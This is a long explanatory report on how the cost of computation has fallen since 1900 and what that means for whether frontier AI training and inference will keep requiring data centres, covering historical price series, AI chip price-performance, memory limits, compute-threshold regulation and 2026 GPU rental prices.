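# The falling price of computation and whether frontier AI will always need data centres

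## What is being measured, and what would it mean to need a data centre?

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, require a very large amount of arithmetic. Companies create the most capable models in data centres, facilities full of networked processors, and mostly run them there too. But the price of computation has fallen for more than a century, and researchers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less computation. This raises the question of whether the best AI will always need data centres or will eventually stop needing them, as some earlier uses of computers did. The answer depends heavily on what "the best AI" and "need" mean.

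### Operations, models and loss

The usual unit of computation in AI is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines it as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store decimals. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research organisation's database of AI models, counts whole-number operations instead for some older systems. "Compute" means the total number of operations a task takes, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. Price-performance is the speed or amount of computation that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys.

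A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes in text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In training, the developer passes a huge body of text through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Inference is the use of the finished model. The parameters stay fixed, and the model generates text one token at a time, including any long reasoning before its answer.

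Training a model takes far more computation than using it to produce a single answer. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and inference at about two operations per parameter for each token that the model reads or writes. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, while an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI. At that speed, one chip would need a fifth of a second to do the arithmetic for the answer and about 190 years to do the arithmetic for the training. With 100,000 chips, the training would take 17 hours at full speed, or perhaps two days at the speeds that real training runs achieve. A computer with enough memory to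 hold a model's parameters can therefore often run a model that it could never have trained.

Developers judge the progress of training by the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of unseen text. Some publications instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. OpenAI measured these losses on its own body of computer code, so they are not directly comparable with other companies' figures. Loss cannot fall to zero because text is partly unpredictable, and Pachocki acknowledges that the lowest achievable loss is unknown.

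A low loss is not the same as a useful ability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use "performance" only for directly measurable quantities such as loss, and "capabilities" for the problems that a model can solve in the real world. Performance improves smoothly, but capabilities may appear abruptly. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the usual measure of loss describes the raw model after pretraining, the first stage of training. It does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model learns, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. Pachocki likewise observes that step-by-step reasoning raises capabilities drastically without lowering the loss. Anyone who says that a "fixed capability" has become cheaper therefore needs to specify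 whether they mean a fixed loss, a fixed score on some test, or a fixed level of success at a real task.

### The cost of a capability

A simple accounting identity connects the price of computation to the price of AI:

**cost of a capability = computation it needs ÷ computation a dollar buys**

Better methods reduce the top of the fraction and better or cheaper hardware increases the bottom, so their effects multiply. If a new method needs a third of the computation and new hardware provides twice as much computation per dollar, the cost falls to a sixth. Pilz and colleagues express the same relationship as the performance an investment produces, p = f_a(f_h(i)). Hardware price-performance, f_h, converts an investment of i dollars into a number of operations, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts those operations into performance, p. The relationship also applies to inference, where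 the relevant quantity is the computation needed for one answer or one completed task.

Sources state rates of change either as growth per year or as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, it doubles every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g months, where ln is the natural logarithm. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, which is a doubling every nine months. Conversely, a doubling time of T months means annual growth by a factor of 2^(12/T), so a quantity that doubles every two years grows by about 41% a year. The same formulas give halving times for quantities that shrink.

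Pilz and colleagues report figures that allow a rough test of the identity. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold. They also report that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and that the computation needed for this accuracy halved every nine months. Over four years, those rates imply a fourfold gain from hardware and a fortyfold gain from methods, which multiply to about 160-fold. Some of the agreement is probably luck, since both rates are averages over longer periods, but neither factor alone comes close to explaining the fall.

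The identity leaves out salaries, data and the cost of failed experiments. Its two factors also can't always be separated. Chips that work with less precise numbers perform more operations per dollar, but this helps only if the training method tolerates the loss of precision. An analyst who counts such a gain under both hardware and methods will overstate the total.

### Four questions that sound like one

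"Does AI need data centres?" is really four separate questions, because it can be about training a model or running one, and about either the best model of the day or a fixed level of capability.

| | The best model of its day | Today's capability, some years later |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Does creating the most capable model in existence take a data centre? | Will creating a model as good as today's best still take one? |
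| **Running** | Does using the most capable model in existence take a data centre? | Will using a model as good as today's best still take one? |

Chess shows that the best system of its day can need special hardware even though later systems reach the same level without it. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The machine filled two cabinets and contained 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips designed for chess. In 2009 a program called Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and one draw, and programs on phones can now beat even the strongest human players. A phone did not have to be the strongest chess computer to reach Deep Blue's level, and a chess program still searches more positions on a larger machine.

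The Deep Blue example tells us little about training, because its engineers wrote much of its chess knowledge by hand. In present-day AI, the difference between training a model and running it matters a great deal, because a company can train a model in a data centre and publish the parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run it without repeating the training. Developers can also compress a large model or train a smaller one to imitate it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that such techniques let models run on a wider range of hardware than would be suitable for training. Home computers may therefore be able to run a model with a given capability long before anyone could train such a model on one.

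### Why "always" refers to a moving frontier

The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given date, so it moves as new systems appear. If a laptop can one day run a model as capable as the best of 2024, that level of capability will no longer need a data centre, but the best models of that day still might.

Pilz and colleagues explain why cheap computation need not close this gap. Greater efficiency has an "access effect", meaning a given level of performance costs less, and a "performance effect", meaning a given amount of money yields more performance. Suppose one developer spends $10,000 on training and another spends $1 billion, and both become ten times more efficient. The small developer can now do what used to cost $100,000, and the large one what would have cost $10 billion, but the ratio between them is still 100,000 to one. As long as more computation keeps improving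 performance, the developer with the larger budget stays ahead.

That condition could fail. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, and Pilz and colleagues use them to illustrate a performance ceiling, near which further spending gains almost nothing and smaller developers catch up. It is much less clear whether general AI has such a ceiling and, if so, whether it is within reach. Because the claim includes the word "always", no finite number of years in which data centres stayed ahead could prove it. The version about training would be refuted if, at any date, the best existing model had been trained on ordinary office computers.

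### What counts as a data centre, and as not needing one

European Union law provides a starting point. ERA's *Data centre service*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, quotes a cybersecurity directive that refers to structures dedicated to housing, connecting and operating computing equipment centrally, together with their power supply and environmental control. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report on data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. That is enough for about 700 H100 chips, which draw up to about 700 watts each, or fewer if the rest of the servers is included. An ordinary wall socket supplies a few kilowatts at most.

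A data centre can therefore be defined as a facility that houses many networked processors with dedicated power and cooling, as opposed to a single computer in a home or office. A server room of a few dozen kilowatts falls between the two, but the exact boundary hardly matters for frontier AI. Epoch AI records that the largest AI data centre had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and about 300,000 in June 2025, and that the record has doubled every seven months since 2024. Facilities of that size are several hundred times larger than the Commission's threshold.

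"Needing" a data centre is harder to define. Companies serve their models from data centres partly because they have millions of customers, and Sastry and colleagues observe that inference for all users combined generally costs many times as much as training, while a single user may need far less. The fair test for running a model is therefore whether one person could use a copy at a practical speed on one computer. Even this depends on the task. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, stress that the capabilities of advanced systems increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. A copy that answers questions well on a desktop computer may therefore be less capable than the same model run with far more computation.

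Training a model without a data centre counts only if the model is the best in existence on the day it is finished, so the single chip that would take 190 years does not count. Many small computers in separate homes and offices, working together over the internet, would count as doing without a data centre, though they would still supply a great deal of computation. The case is less clear if a model trained on modest equipment relies on methods or training text that other people produced with the help of a data centre.

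### Who can build, and who can regulate

A developer can need a data centre without needing to own one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 survey, notes that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since many are available remotely through cloud services. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers, including Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta, together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. The leaders still operate at a larger scale than others. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

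Large facilities appeal to regulators because they are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues argue that data, algorithms and trained models are difficult to control because they are easy to share, whereas chips are physical objects that officials can count and suppliers can withhold, and they come from a very concentrated industry. Running a single copy of a finished model may take so little computation that authorities would find it extremely difficult to tell which computer was doing it. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on the use of AI would not be enough against the most severe risks without rules on its development. Governments would have some time to prepare if dangerous capabilities reached home computers some years after first appearing, but they would lose much of their ability to see such capabilities coming if frontier training itself moved out of data centres.

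Some laws already use training compute as a proxy for risk. The EU AI Act places requirements on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

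Better methods have the opposite effect, because they let a very capable model stay below a fixed threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. As the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he warned that a 10²⁶ threshold could miss some highly capable models, and Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵ for large developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful systems than individual models, partly because technical criteria go out of date quickly. Their proposal depends less on the exact amount of computation, but it works best if building frontier AI continues to require a large company.

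## How far has the price of computation fallen since 1900?

Computation has become roughly a trillion times cheaper since 1900, after adjusting for inflation. This estimate comes from William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, who collected the prices and speeds of calculating devices from nineteenth-century adding machines to personal computers. He revised the study several times, and the figures in circulation come from different versions. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001) covered 107 devices, a later draft (Nordhaus, 2002) covered 187, and the published article, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), covered 253.

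He starts with a clerk using pencil and paper. By his estimate, manufacturers had built only about 700 mechanical calculators by 1880, and sales grew rapidly around 1900. In 1909 the adding-machine maker Burroughs reported that a clerk needed nine minutes to add up a set of ledger figures by hand and a minute and a half with its machine. Electrically driven calculators followed, and then computers built from relays (switches moved by an electromagnet), valves (vacuum tubes, which switch without moving parts) and transistors. Since 1971 manufacturers have put a whole processor on a single chip, called a microprocessor.

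### One scale for clerks and computers

In the 2007 article, a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds has one unit of computer power. Almost all commercial machines before the Second World War could only add, so Nordhaus compared them by the time an addition took and treated multiplication as repeated addition. For machines with more varied abilities he borrowed a formula from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University:

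**computer power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]**

The top of the fraction approximates the information that one operation delivers, and the bottom is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For computers from the Second World War until about 1975, Nordhaus used a similar formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, which also counts the time spent moving data in and out. For later machines he used benchmarks, standard sets of programs that include chess, image recognition and weather modelling. He then linked these measures into a single scale. On that scale, the VAX 11-780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s that the industry used as a reference, is about 150 million times as powerful as a clerk.

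Errors could build up along such a chain of measures, so Nordhaus had a colleague time a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell personal computer. Applying Moravec's formula directly to those times gave a machine 470 billion times as powerful as a clerk, and the chain gave 410 billion. The chain is therefore sound for arithmetic, but people also buy computers for other tasks.

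Nordhaus calculated the cost per computation from each machine's price by assuming 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year, and adding running costs. He then adjusted the result in two ways. He divided it by the general price level to show how much other consumption a buyer gives up, and by wages to show how many hours of work it takes to pay for a computation. For the general price level, the 2001 chart, which AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reproduces, used consumer prices, while the 2007 article used the broader price index for the whole economy.

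### A trillionfold, counted several ways

A million seconds (about 278 hours) of calculation by a clerk cost roughly $460 in 2006 dollars. By 2006, a personal computer could do the same amount for about $6 × 10⁻¹¹. Nordhaus estimates that between manual calculation and 2006, computation became 2.05 trillion times faster, while its cost fell by a factor of 7.1 trillion relative to other prices and 73 trillion relative to wages. The article's abstract gives a slightly wider range, 1.7 to 76 trillion. The two cost figures differ by a factor of ten because an hour's pay bought about ten times as much in 2006 as in 1850.

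These gains are measured from manual calculation, which Nordhaus dates to 1850, not from 1900. In a September 2001 draft, Nordhaus estimated that the gain since 1900 was one to five trillion-fold, depending on whether the cost of computation is compared with prices or wages. In the 2007 data, computation on the median device of 2000–2006 was about 670 billion times cheaper, relative to other prices, than on the median device of 1900–1939. "About a trillion" is therefore right for the period since 1900 to within a factor of a few.

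A trillionfold gain over 100 years is an average growth rate of 32% a year (10^(12/100) ≈ 1.32). At that rate, computation per dollar doubles about every two and a half years, or 40 times in the century. A gain of five trillionfold would average 34% a year, so the average hardly depends on which end of the range is right.

However, the average does not describe any period well. In the 2001 draft, Nordhaus found perhaps a tenfold gain in the century before the Second World War, followed by growth of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. The 2002 draft lowered the later rate to close to 50%. The 2007 article gives 45% a year since 1945, but this is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to ordinary growth of e^0.45 − 1, or 57%. Small differences in the annual rate matter because, over 61 years, growth of 55% a year multiplies a quantity by 400 billion, while growth of 50% multiplies it by 55 billion.

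The following rates come from the regression in the 2007 article, converted to ordinary annual growth.

| Period | Annual growth in computation per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

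Nordhaus's best estimate for the break in the trend is 1944, though the data don't clearly distinguish that year from the years around it. He could not explain the slower progress of the 1960s and 1970s.

### The curves of Moravec and Kurzweil

Two better-known charts show a smoother history. Moravec's *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998) plots how many million instructions per second (MIPS) $1,000 would buy, using 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. He describes a thousandfold rise in the speed of calculation between 1900 and 1940, a millionfold rise by 1980 and a still faster pace afterwards. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he adds that computing power doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s.

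The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil went further and argued that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he fits the twentieth-century data with the formula

**S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)**

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The formula starts at 10⁻⁵ in 1900 and reaches about 2.5 billion in 2000, a gain of 250 trillion. That is at least 50 times Nordhaus's estimate for the century. Much of the disagreement comes from the years before 1940, for which Kurzweil's formula implies a gain of about 6,000 times, against Moravec's thousand and Nordhaus's ten.

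The resemblance between such charts is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share data. *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, the list of sources for Kurzweil's chart, includes Moravec's table of computers and one of his books. Nordhaus also started with Moravec's figures, although he checked them and found some inaccurate. The research group AI Impacts compared four long-run datasets and found that two relied largely on Moravec's work. A third, by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, uses prices that John McCallum compiled, and Nordhaus also relied on McCallum for recent machines.

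With that caution, estimates for the period since the 1940s agree fairly well. AI Impacts estimates that instructions per dollar have grown tenfold roughly every five years, or 58% a year. It calls growth before the 1940s "ambiguous and small".

### Is it one smooth exponential?

Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but almost any history can look straight on a chart that covers 15 factors of ten. A machine that costs ten times more than the trend predicts sits only a fifteenth of the chart's height from the line. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues therefore tested statistically for steady exponential growth in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), using six long series that included calculations per second and their cost. They rejected a single exponential in all six. Two exponentials joined at a break fitted better, as did a curve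 with steadily shrinking doubling times, but the data were not enough to distinguish between these two. Nordhaus's sudden break and Kurzweil's gradual acceleration therefore both remain possible descriptions.

The data from before 1940 are the weakest in the record, but they are needed to tell whether computation per dollar has risen steadily since 1900. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from that period and considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for the same early machine differ by up to a factor of three. His 2002 regression had computation per dollar shrinking by 1.5% a year between 1850 and 1940, while his 2007 regression had it growing by 0.6%, and neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. The large errors in this period could hide a modest upward trend, but they are not evidence of a steady one.

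The table of machines in Nordhaus's 2002 draft only partly supports Kurzweil's famous chart, whose curve seems to run smoothly through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. A computation on the Harvard Mark I, a relay computer of 1944, cost about four times as much as one on a Burroughs adding machine of 1905. Computation on ENIAC, built from valves in 1946, was about 230 times cheaper than on the Mark I and 20 times cheaper than on the best earlier relay machine, Konrad Zuse's Z3. The later change from valves to transistors brought no comparable drop in price. BRLESC, which Nordhaus lists as a valve machine of 1961, computed nearly as cheaply as the transistorised PDP-1 of 1960.

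There have been few chances to test the lesson people usually draw from the chart, that a new technology takes over whenever an old one runs out. Between 1975 and 2006, the price of computation fell more than ten-millionfold by Nordhaus's rates while engineers were improving one technology, the microprocessor.

The measured fall in price also depends on which machines are counted. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), by the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, explains that each dot on Kurzweil's chart is the price-performance record of its day. Nagy and colleagues also used only records. Records are a reasonable way to trace the best available technology, but a series of them can never go down, and it leaves out most of what people bought. In Nordhaus's data, a computation on an IBM 1620 of 1960 cost over 200 times as much as one on the PDP-1 of the same year.

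The choice of test also affects the estimated rate of progress. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar grew by 68% a year on WorldBench, a test based on everyday office programs, and by 86% on Nordhaus's own measure. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of 2.7. A comparison that AI Impacts takes from Sandberg and Bostrom is more relevant to AI. They found that instructions per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, but floating-point operations per dollar only every 7.7 years. If both rates held for 50 years, the results would differ by a factor of more than 250.

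Official statistics show a much slower fall in prices. From 1969 to 2004 the US government's price index for computers and peripherals fell by about 19% a year relative to other prices, in logarithmic terms, while Nordhaus's price of computation fell by about 51%. Over the whole period, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 70,000. Nordhaus suggests the main reason is that the price of a computer covers much besides computation. In late 2005 a Dell machine cost $809, including $218 for the processor, and the price of drives, ports, assembly and software did not fall nearly as fast. He also objects that the official method values computers by their components rather than their measured performance. Nordhaus's figure is more useful to buyers of raw computation, such as AI developers, though the official one is closer to what a household would see when replacing its computer.

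### Why Moore's law is a different trend

Writers often treat the falling price of computation as "Moore's law", after Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel. In 1965 Moore wrote about the number of components on an integrated circuit, a single chip carrying many transistors and other parts. The number that made each component cheapest to produce had been doubling every year, and he expected this to continue for at least a decade. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. The popular figure of 18 months, which Nordhaus attributes to Moore, falls between the two.

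Moore's observation is about how many transistors manufacturers can fit on a chip. As a speaker in STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024) points out, customers buy computation and storage rather than transistors. How much computation they get per dollar also depends on the chip's price, how fast its transistors switch and how well the design uses them.

The price of computation and Moore's law also have different histories. Computation had already been getting cheaper at about 50% a year for two decades when Moore wrote his article, at first without any integrated circuits. Nordhaus's 2007 article found that computer power grew 18 percentage points a year faster from 1982 to 2001 than Moore's law would imply. Since 2000 the relationship has reversed. Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) found that the performance of ordinary processors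 improved more slowly than a doubling every two years throughout the period it studied.

### What happened after 2000

Nordhaus ended his 2007 article by observing that computing showed "no slackening of innovation". In a 2015 update, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, he put the average rate for 1940–2012 at 53% a year, but acknowledged that improvement in the speed of individual chips might have slowed over the previous decade.

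Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton, economists at the University of Cambridge, extended the measurements to 2022. They matched chip prices to scores on the SPEC benchmarks, a later generation of the tests that Nordhaus used. They made separate estimates for central processing units (CPUs), which do a computer's general work, and graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once and now carry out most AI computation. Since nobody knows what share of the world's computing runs on GPUs, they also built three combined indices, in which the GPU share ends at 5%, 45% and 50%. Their tables express growth in base-10 logarithms, so an entry of 19.5% means growth by a factor of 10^0.195, or 57% a year. The results below are converted to ordinary annual growth rates.

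| Period | CPUs | GPUs | Combined indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 57% | no data | 55–57% |
| 2005–2015 | 23% | 39% (from 2006) | 23–26% |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 21% | 4–21% |

In Coyle and Hampton's estimates, annual growth in computation per dollar fell by more than half after 2005 for CPUs and for all three combined indices. This fits poorly with their conclusion that the decline in the cost of computation slowed from the mid-2010s "but not earlier". The total amount of work that CPUs with many cores could do at once, regardless of price, did keep growing at its earlier pace until about 2015. The slowdown after 2005 also has a known cause. Around 2004, shrinking transistors stopped bringing proportional savings in power, and clock speeds stalled.

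How fast the price has fallen in recent years depends almost entirely on how much of the work suits a GPU. By 2022, the decline had nearly stopped for programs that run only on CPUs, while for AI developers it had slowed to a rate comparable with that of 1975–1985. AI Impacts found a similar slowdown from about 2011 to 2017, when the cheapest hardware was improving by 15% to 26% a year, a rate that would take 10 to 16 years to produce a tenfold improvement.

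### What a long record can say about the next decades

Forecasts based on these curves can now be checked against actual prices. Kurzweil's formula predicts that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that his trend continued to 2023, with AMD's RX 7600, a graphics card from that year, as the latest point. The card performs about 22 trillion floating-point operations per second and launched at $269, so $1,000 bought about 8 × 10¹³ per second, roughly a hundredth of what the formula predicts. Between the formula's value for 2000 and the card's in 2023, computation per dollar grew by an average of about 57% a year. This matches the post-war average but does not show the acceleration that Kurzweil expected. It also compares the general-purpose processors of 2000 with a chip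 that reaches its full speed only on highly parallel work.

Moravec came closer. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that matching the brain would take about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, and expected cheap machines to have that power in the 2020s. If a floating-point operation on a graphics card counts as an instruction, he was about right on the hardware, whether or not his estimate for the brain was correct. Other forecasts were too cautious. Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power* (2009) describes an earlier forecast that a machine with roughly the power thought necessary would cost $1,000 around 2020. It reports that only two years after that forecast, graphics cards had already put such a machine within a hobbyist's reach.

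Even with a century of data, it is unclear which growth rate to project. In 2002 Nordhaus calculated that a computer with the capacity of a human brain, about a million times that of a top personal computer at the time, would cost around $2,000 by 2025 if the growth rate at the time, 80% a year, continued. Over those 23 years, that rate would multiply computation per dollar by about 740,000. The same data also give averages of 55% a year since 1940, which would multiply it by 24,000, and 32% for the whole century, which would multiply it by only 600. Nagy and colleagues found the same problem with their curves, which lie close together over the past but diverge widely when extended by a few decades.

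Computation became vastly cheaper over a long period and through several changes of technology, so a slow decade is poor evidence that progress has ended. The slow decade of 1975–1985, for example, came just before the fastest one. But the data do not guarantee another recovery, because a curve fitted to past prices does not account for the physics or economics of the next technology.

Cheaper computation did not automatically give AI researchers more of it. Moravec recalls in *Power and Presence* that the power available to a typical AI program stayed near one MIPS from about 1960 to 1990, because researchers moved from $10 million supercomputers to $10,000 workstations as fast as prices fell. The gap between the largest and smallest machines did not close. In Nordhaus's data, the fastest supercomputer was about 10,000 times as fast as the best personal computer in 2001 and about 53,000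 times as fast in 2006, although he converted the speeds somewhat differently in the two versions. A large IBM machine cost about 34 times as much per operation as a Dell, and its buyers paid the premium to have that much computation in one place.

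## Is computation for AI still getting cheaper, and how long can that last?

New AI chips gave buyers more computation per dollar each year through 2025, where the best data stop. But in 2026, renting a chip became more expensive, and a memory shortage raised the price of home computers too. Shortages usually end, but chips are also approaching physical limits on how much computation they can do per joule of energy.

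### Two measurements of AI chips

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI collected the prices and speeds of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They measured speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) on 32-bit numbers. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (33% growth a year). It doubled every 2.07 years (40% a year) for the 26 GPUs that researchers had used in well-known machine-learning projects, and every 2.95 years (26% a year) for the best-value GPU of each month.

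Hobbhahn and Besiroglu trusted the doubling time of about two and a half years most, even for AI. The faster rate among machine-learning GPUs may only reflect laboratories starting to buy better ones. It is also based on 26 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years. All of these rates are much slower than "Huang's law", the claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years.

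Their method counts every model once, whether the manufacturer sold a thousand or a million. In August 2026 Venkat Somala of Epoch AI published a measure that gives more weight to the chips on which buyers spent more. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, he calculated

**performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) ÷ Σ(price × units sold)**

where Σ means the sum over 24 models of AI chip, with prices in constant 2025 dollars. This grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, which means a doubling every 1.7 years.

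Somala also had to compare chips that work with numbers of different lengths. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so he multiplied each chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so in both cases it performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ "bit-operations" a second. Developers who learn to train models with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers therefore get a doubling in speed that the 49% does not include.

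The growth was very uneven. Until mid-2024 performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year, because buyers spent most of their money on the H100 and its close relative, the H200, whose prices barely fell. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. At late-2025 prices, the Blackwell chip GB200 offered 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, and the later GB300 offered 2.33 times as much.

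The 49% therefore comes largely from one change of generation, spread over three years. Comparing only the end points gives a slower rate of 40% a year, from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² in late 2025. A longer comparison supports the higher figure. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, which also averages 49% a year over nine years.

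Another possible distortion is that Somala values the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves at roughly what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit. But the Nvidia chips listed separately in his data improved by about 46% a year, so the low prices of Google's and Amazon's chips do not explain the result.

It is less clear that progress has sped up since Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's study, because 49% falls inside their interval for machine-learning GPUs, which corresponds to growth of between 25% and 57% a year. Coyle and Hampton's estimate for GPUs in 2015–2022, 21% a year, is much lower, but they used general benchmarks that don't measure the performance of the circuits AI chips use to multiply large tables of numbers.

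### What peak speed leaves out

These AI-chip figures all use the manufacturer's stated peak speed, which a chip reaches only if data arrive fast enough to keep it busy. AMD's RX 7600 gaming card provided more bit-operations per dollar than AI chips bought in late 2025 did on average. But it has 8 gigabytes of memory, a tenth of what an H100 has, and no fast connection to other cards. Much of an AI chip's price pays for memory and networking.

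Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) illustrates this with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, generating text on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. The model uses about 32 billion parameters for each token. At half a byte each, they take up 16 gigabytes, which the rack can read from memory in 28 microseconds at its peak rate of 576 terabytes a second. The arithmetic, about 64 billion operations, takes less than a tenth of a microsecond. If the rack served only one user, its arithmetic units would sit idle more than 99% of the time.

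Cloud companies avoid most of this waste by serving many users at once, so that reading the parameters once produces a token for each of them. Epoch AI finds that with 8,000-token questions, a rack needs about 870 simultaneous users before arithmetic rather than memory becomes the limit. With 25,000-token questions, 130 users are enough, because the amount of arithmetic rises faster than the amount of data to move.

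Even a busy rack runs below its rated speed. After comparing its calculations with 111 test runs, Epoch AI estimated that chips achieve about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. The memory figure also includes time lost when chips exchange data. These corrections lowered the estimated output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.

A newer chip can also have a higher peak speed without faster memory. A rack of GB300s does 50% more 4-bit operations per second than a rack of GB200s, but both read from memory at the same rate. Somala's measure includes all of this gain, although the extra arithmetic would do little to speed up a long conversation in which the chip is limited by how fast it can read from memory.

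Chips deliver less than their peak speed, but their useful output can grow faster than peak speed when engineers remove a bottleneck. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, Blackwell chips generate up to 30 times as many tokens per second on demanding models as the previous generation did a year earlier. Part of that gain came from a year of improvements to software and to the connections between chips.

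### Rents rose in 2026

Many AI developers rent chips by the hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. On-demand chips of every type had sold out, and customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers, but it also sells market data and helps AI laboratories find chips to rent.

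Rents fell for two years before the rise. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, most H100 contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. By April 2026 the range was $2.10 to $2.70, so rents had regained much of what they had lost but were still below their early 2023 level.

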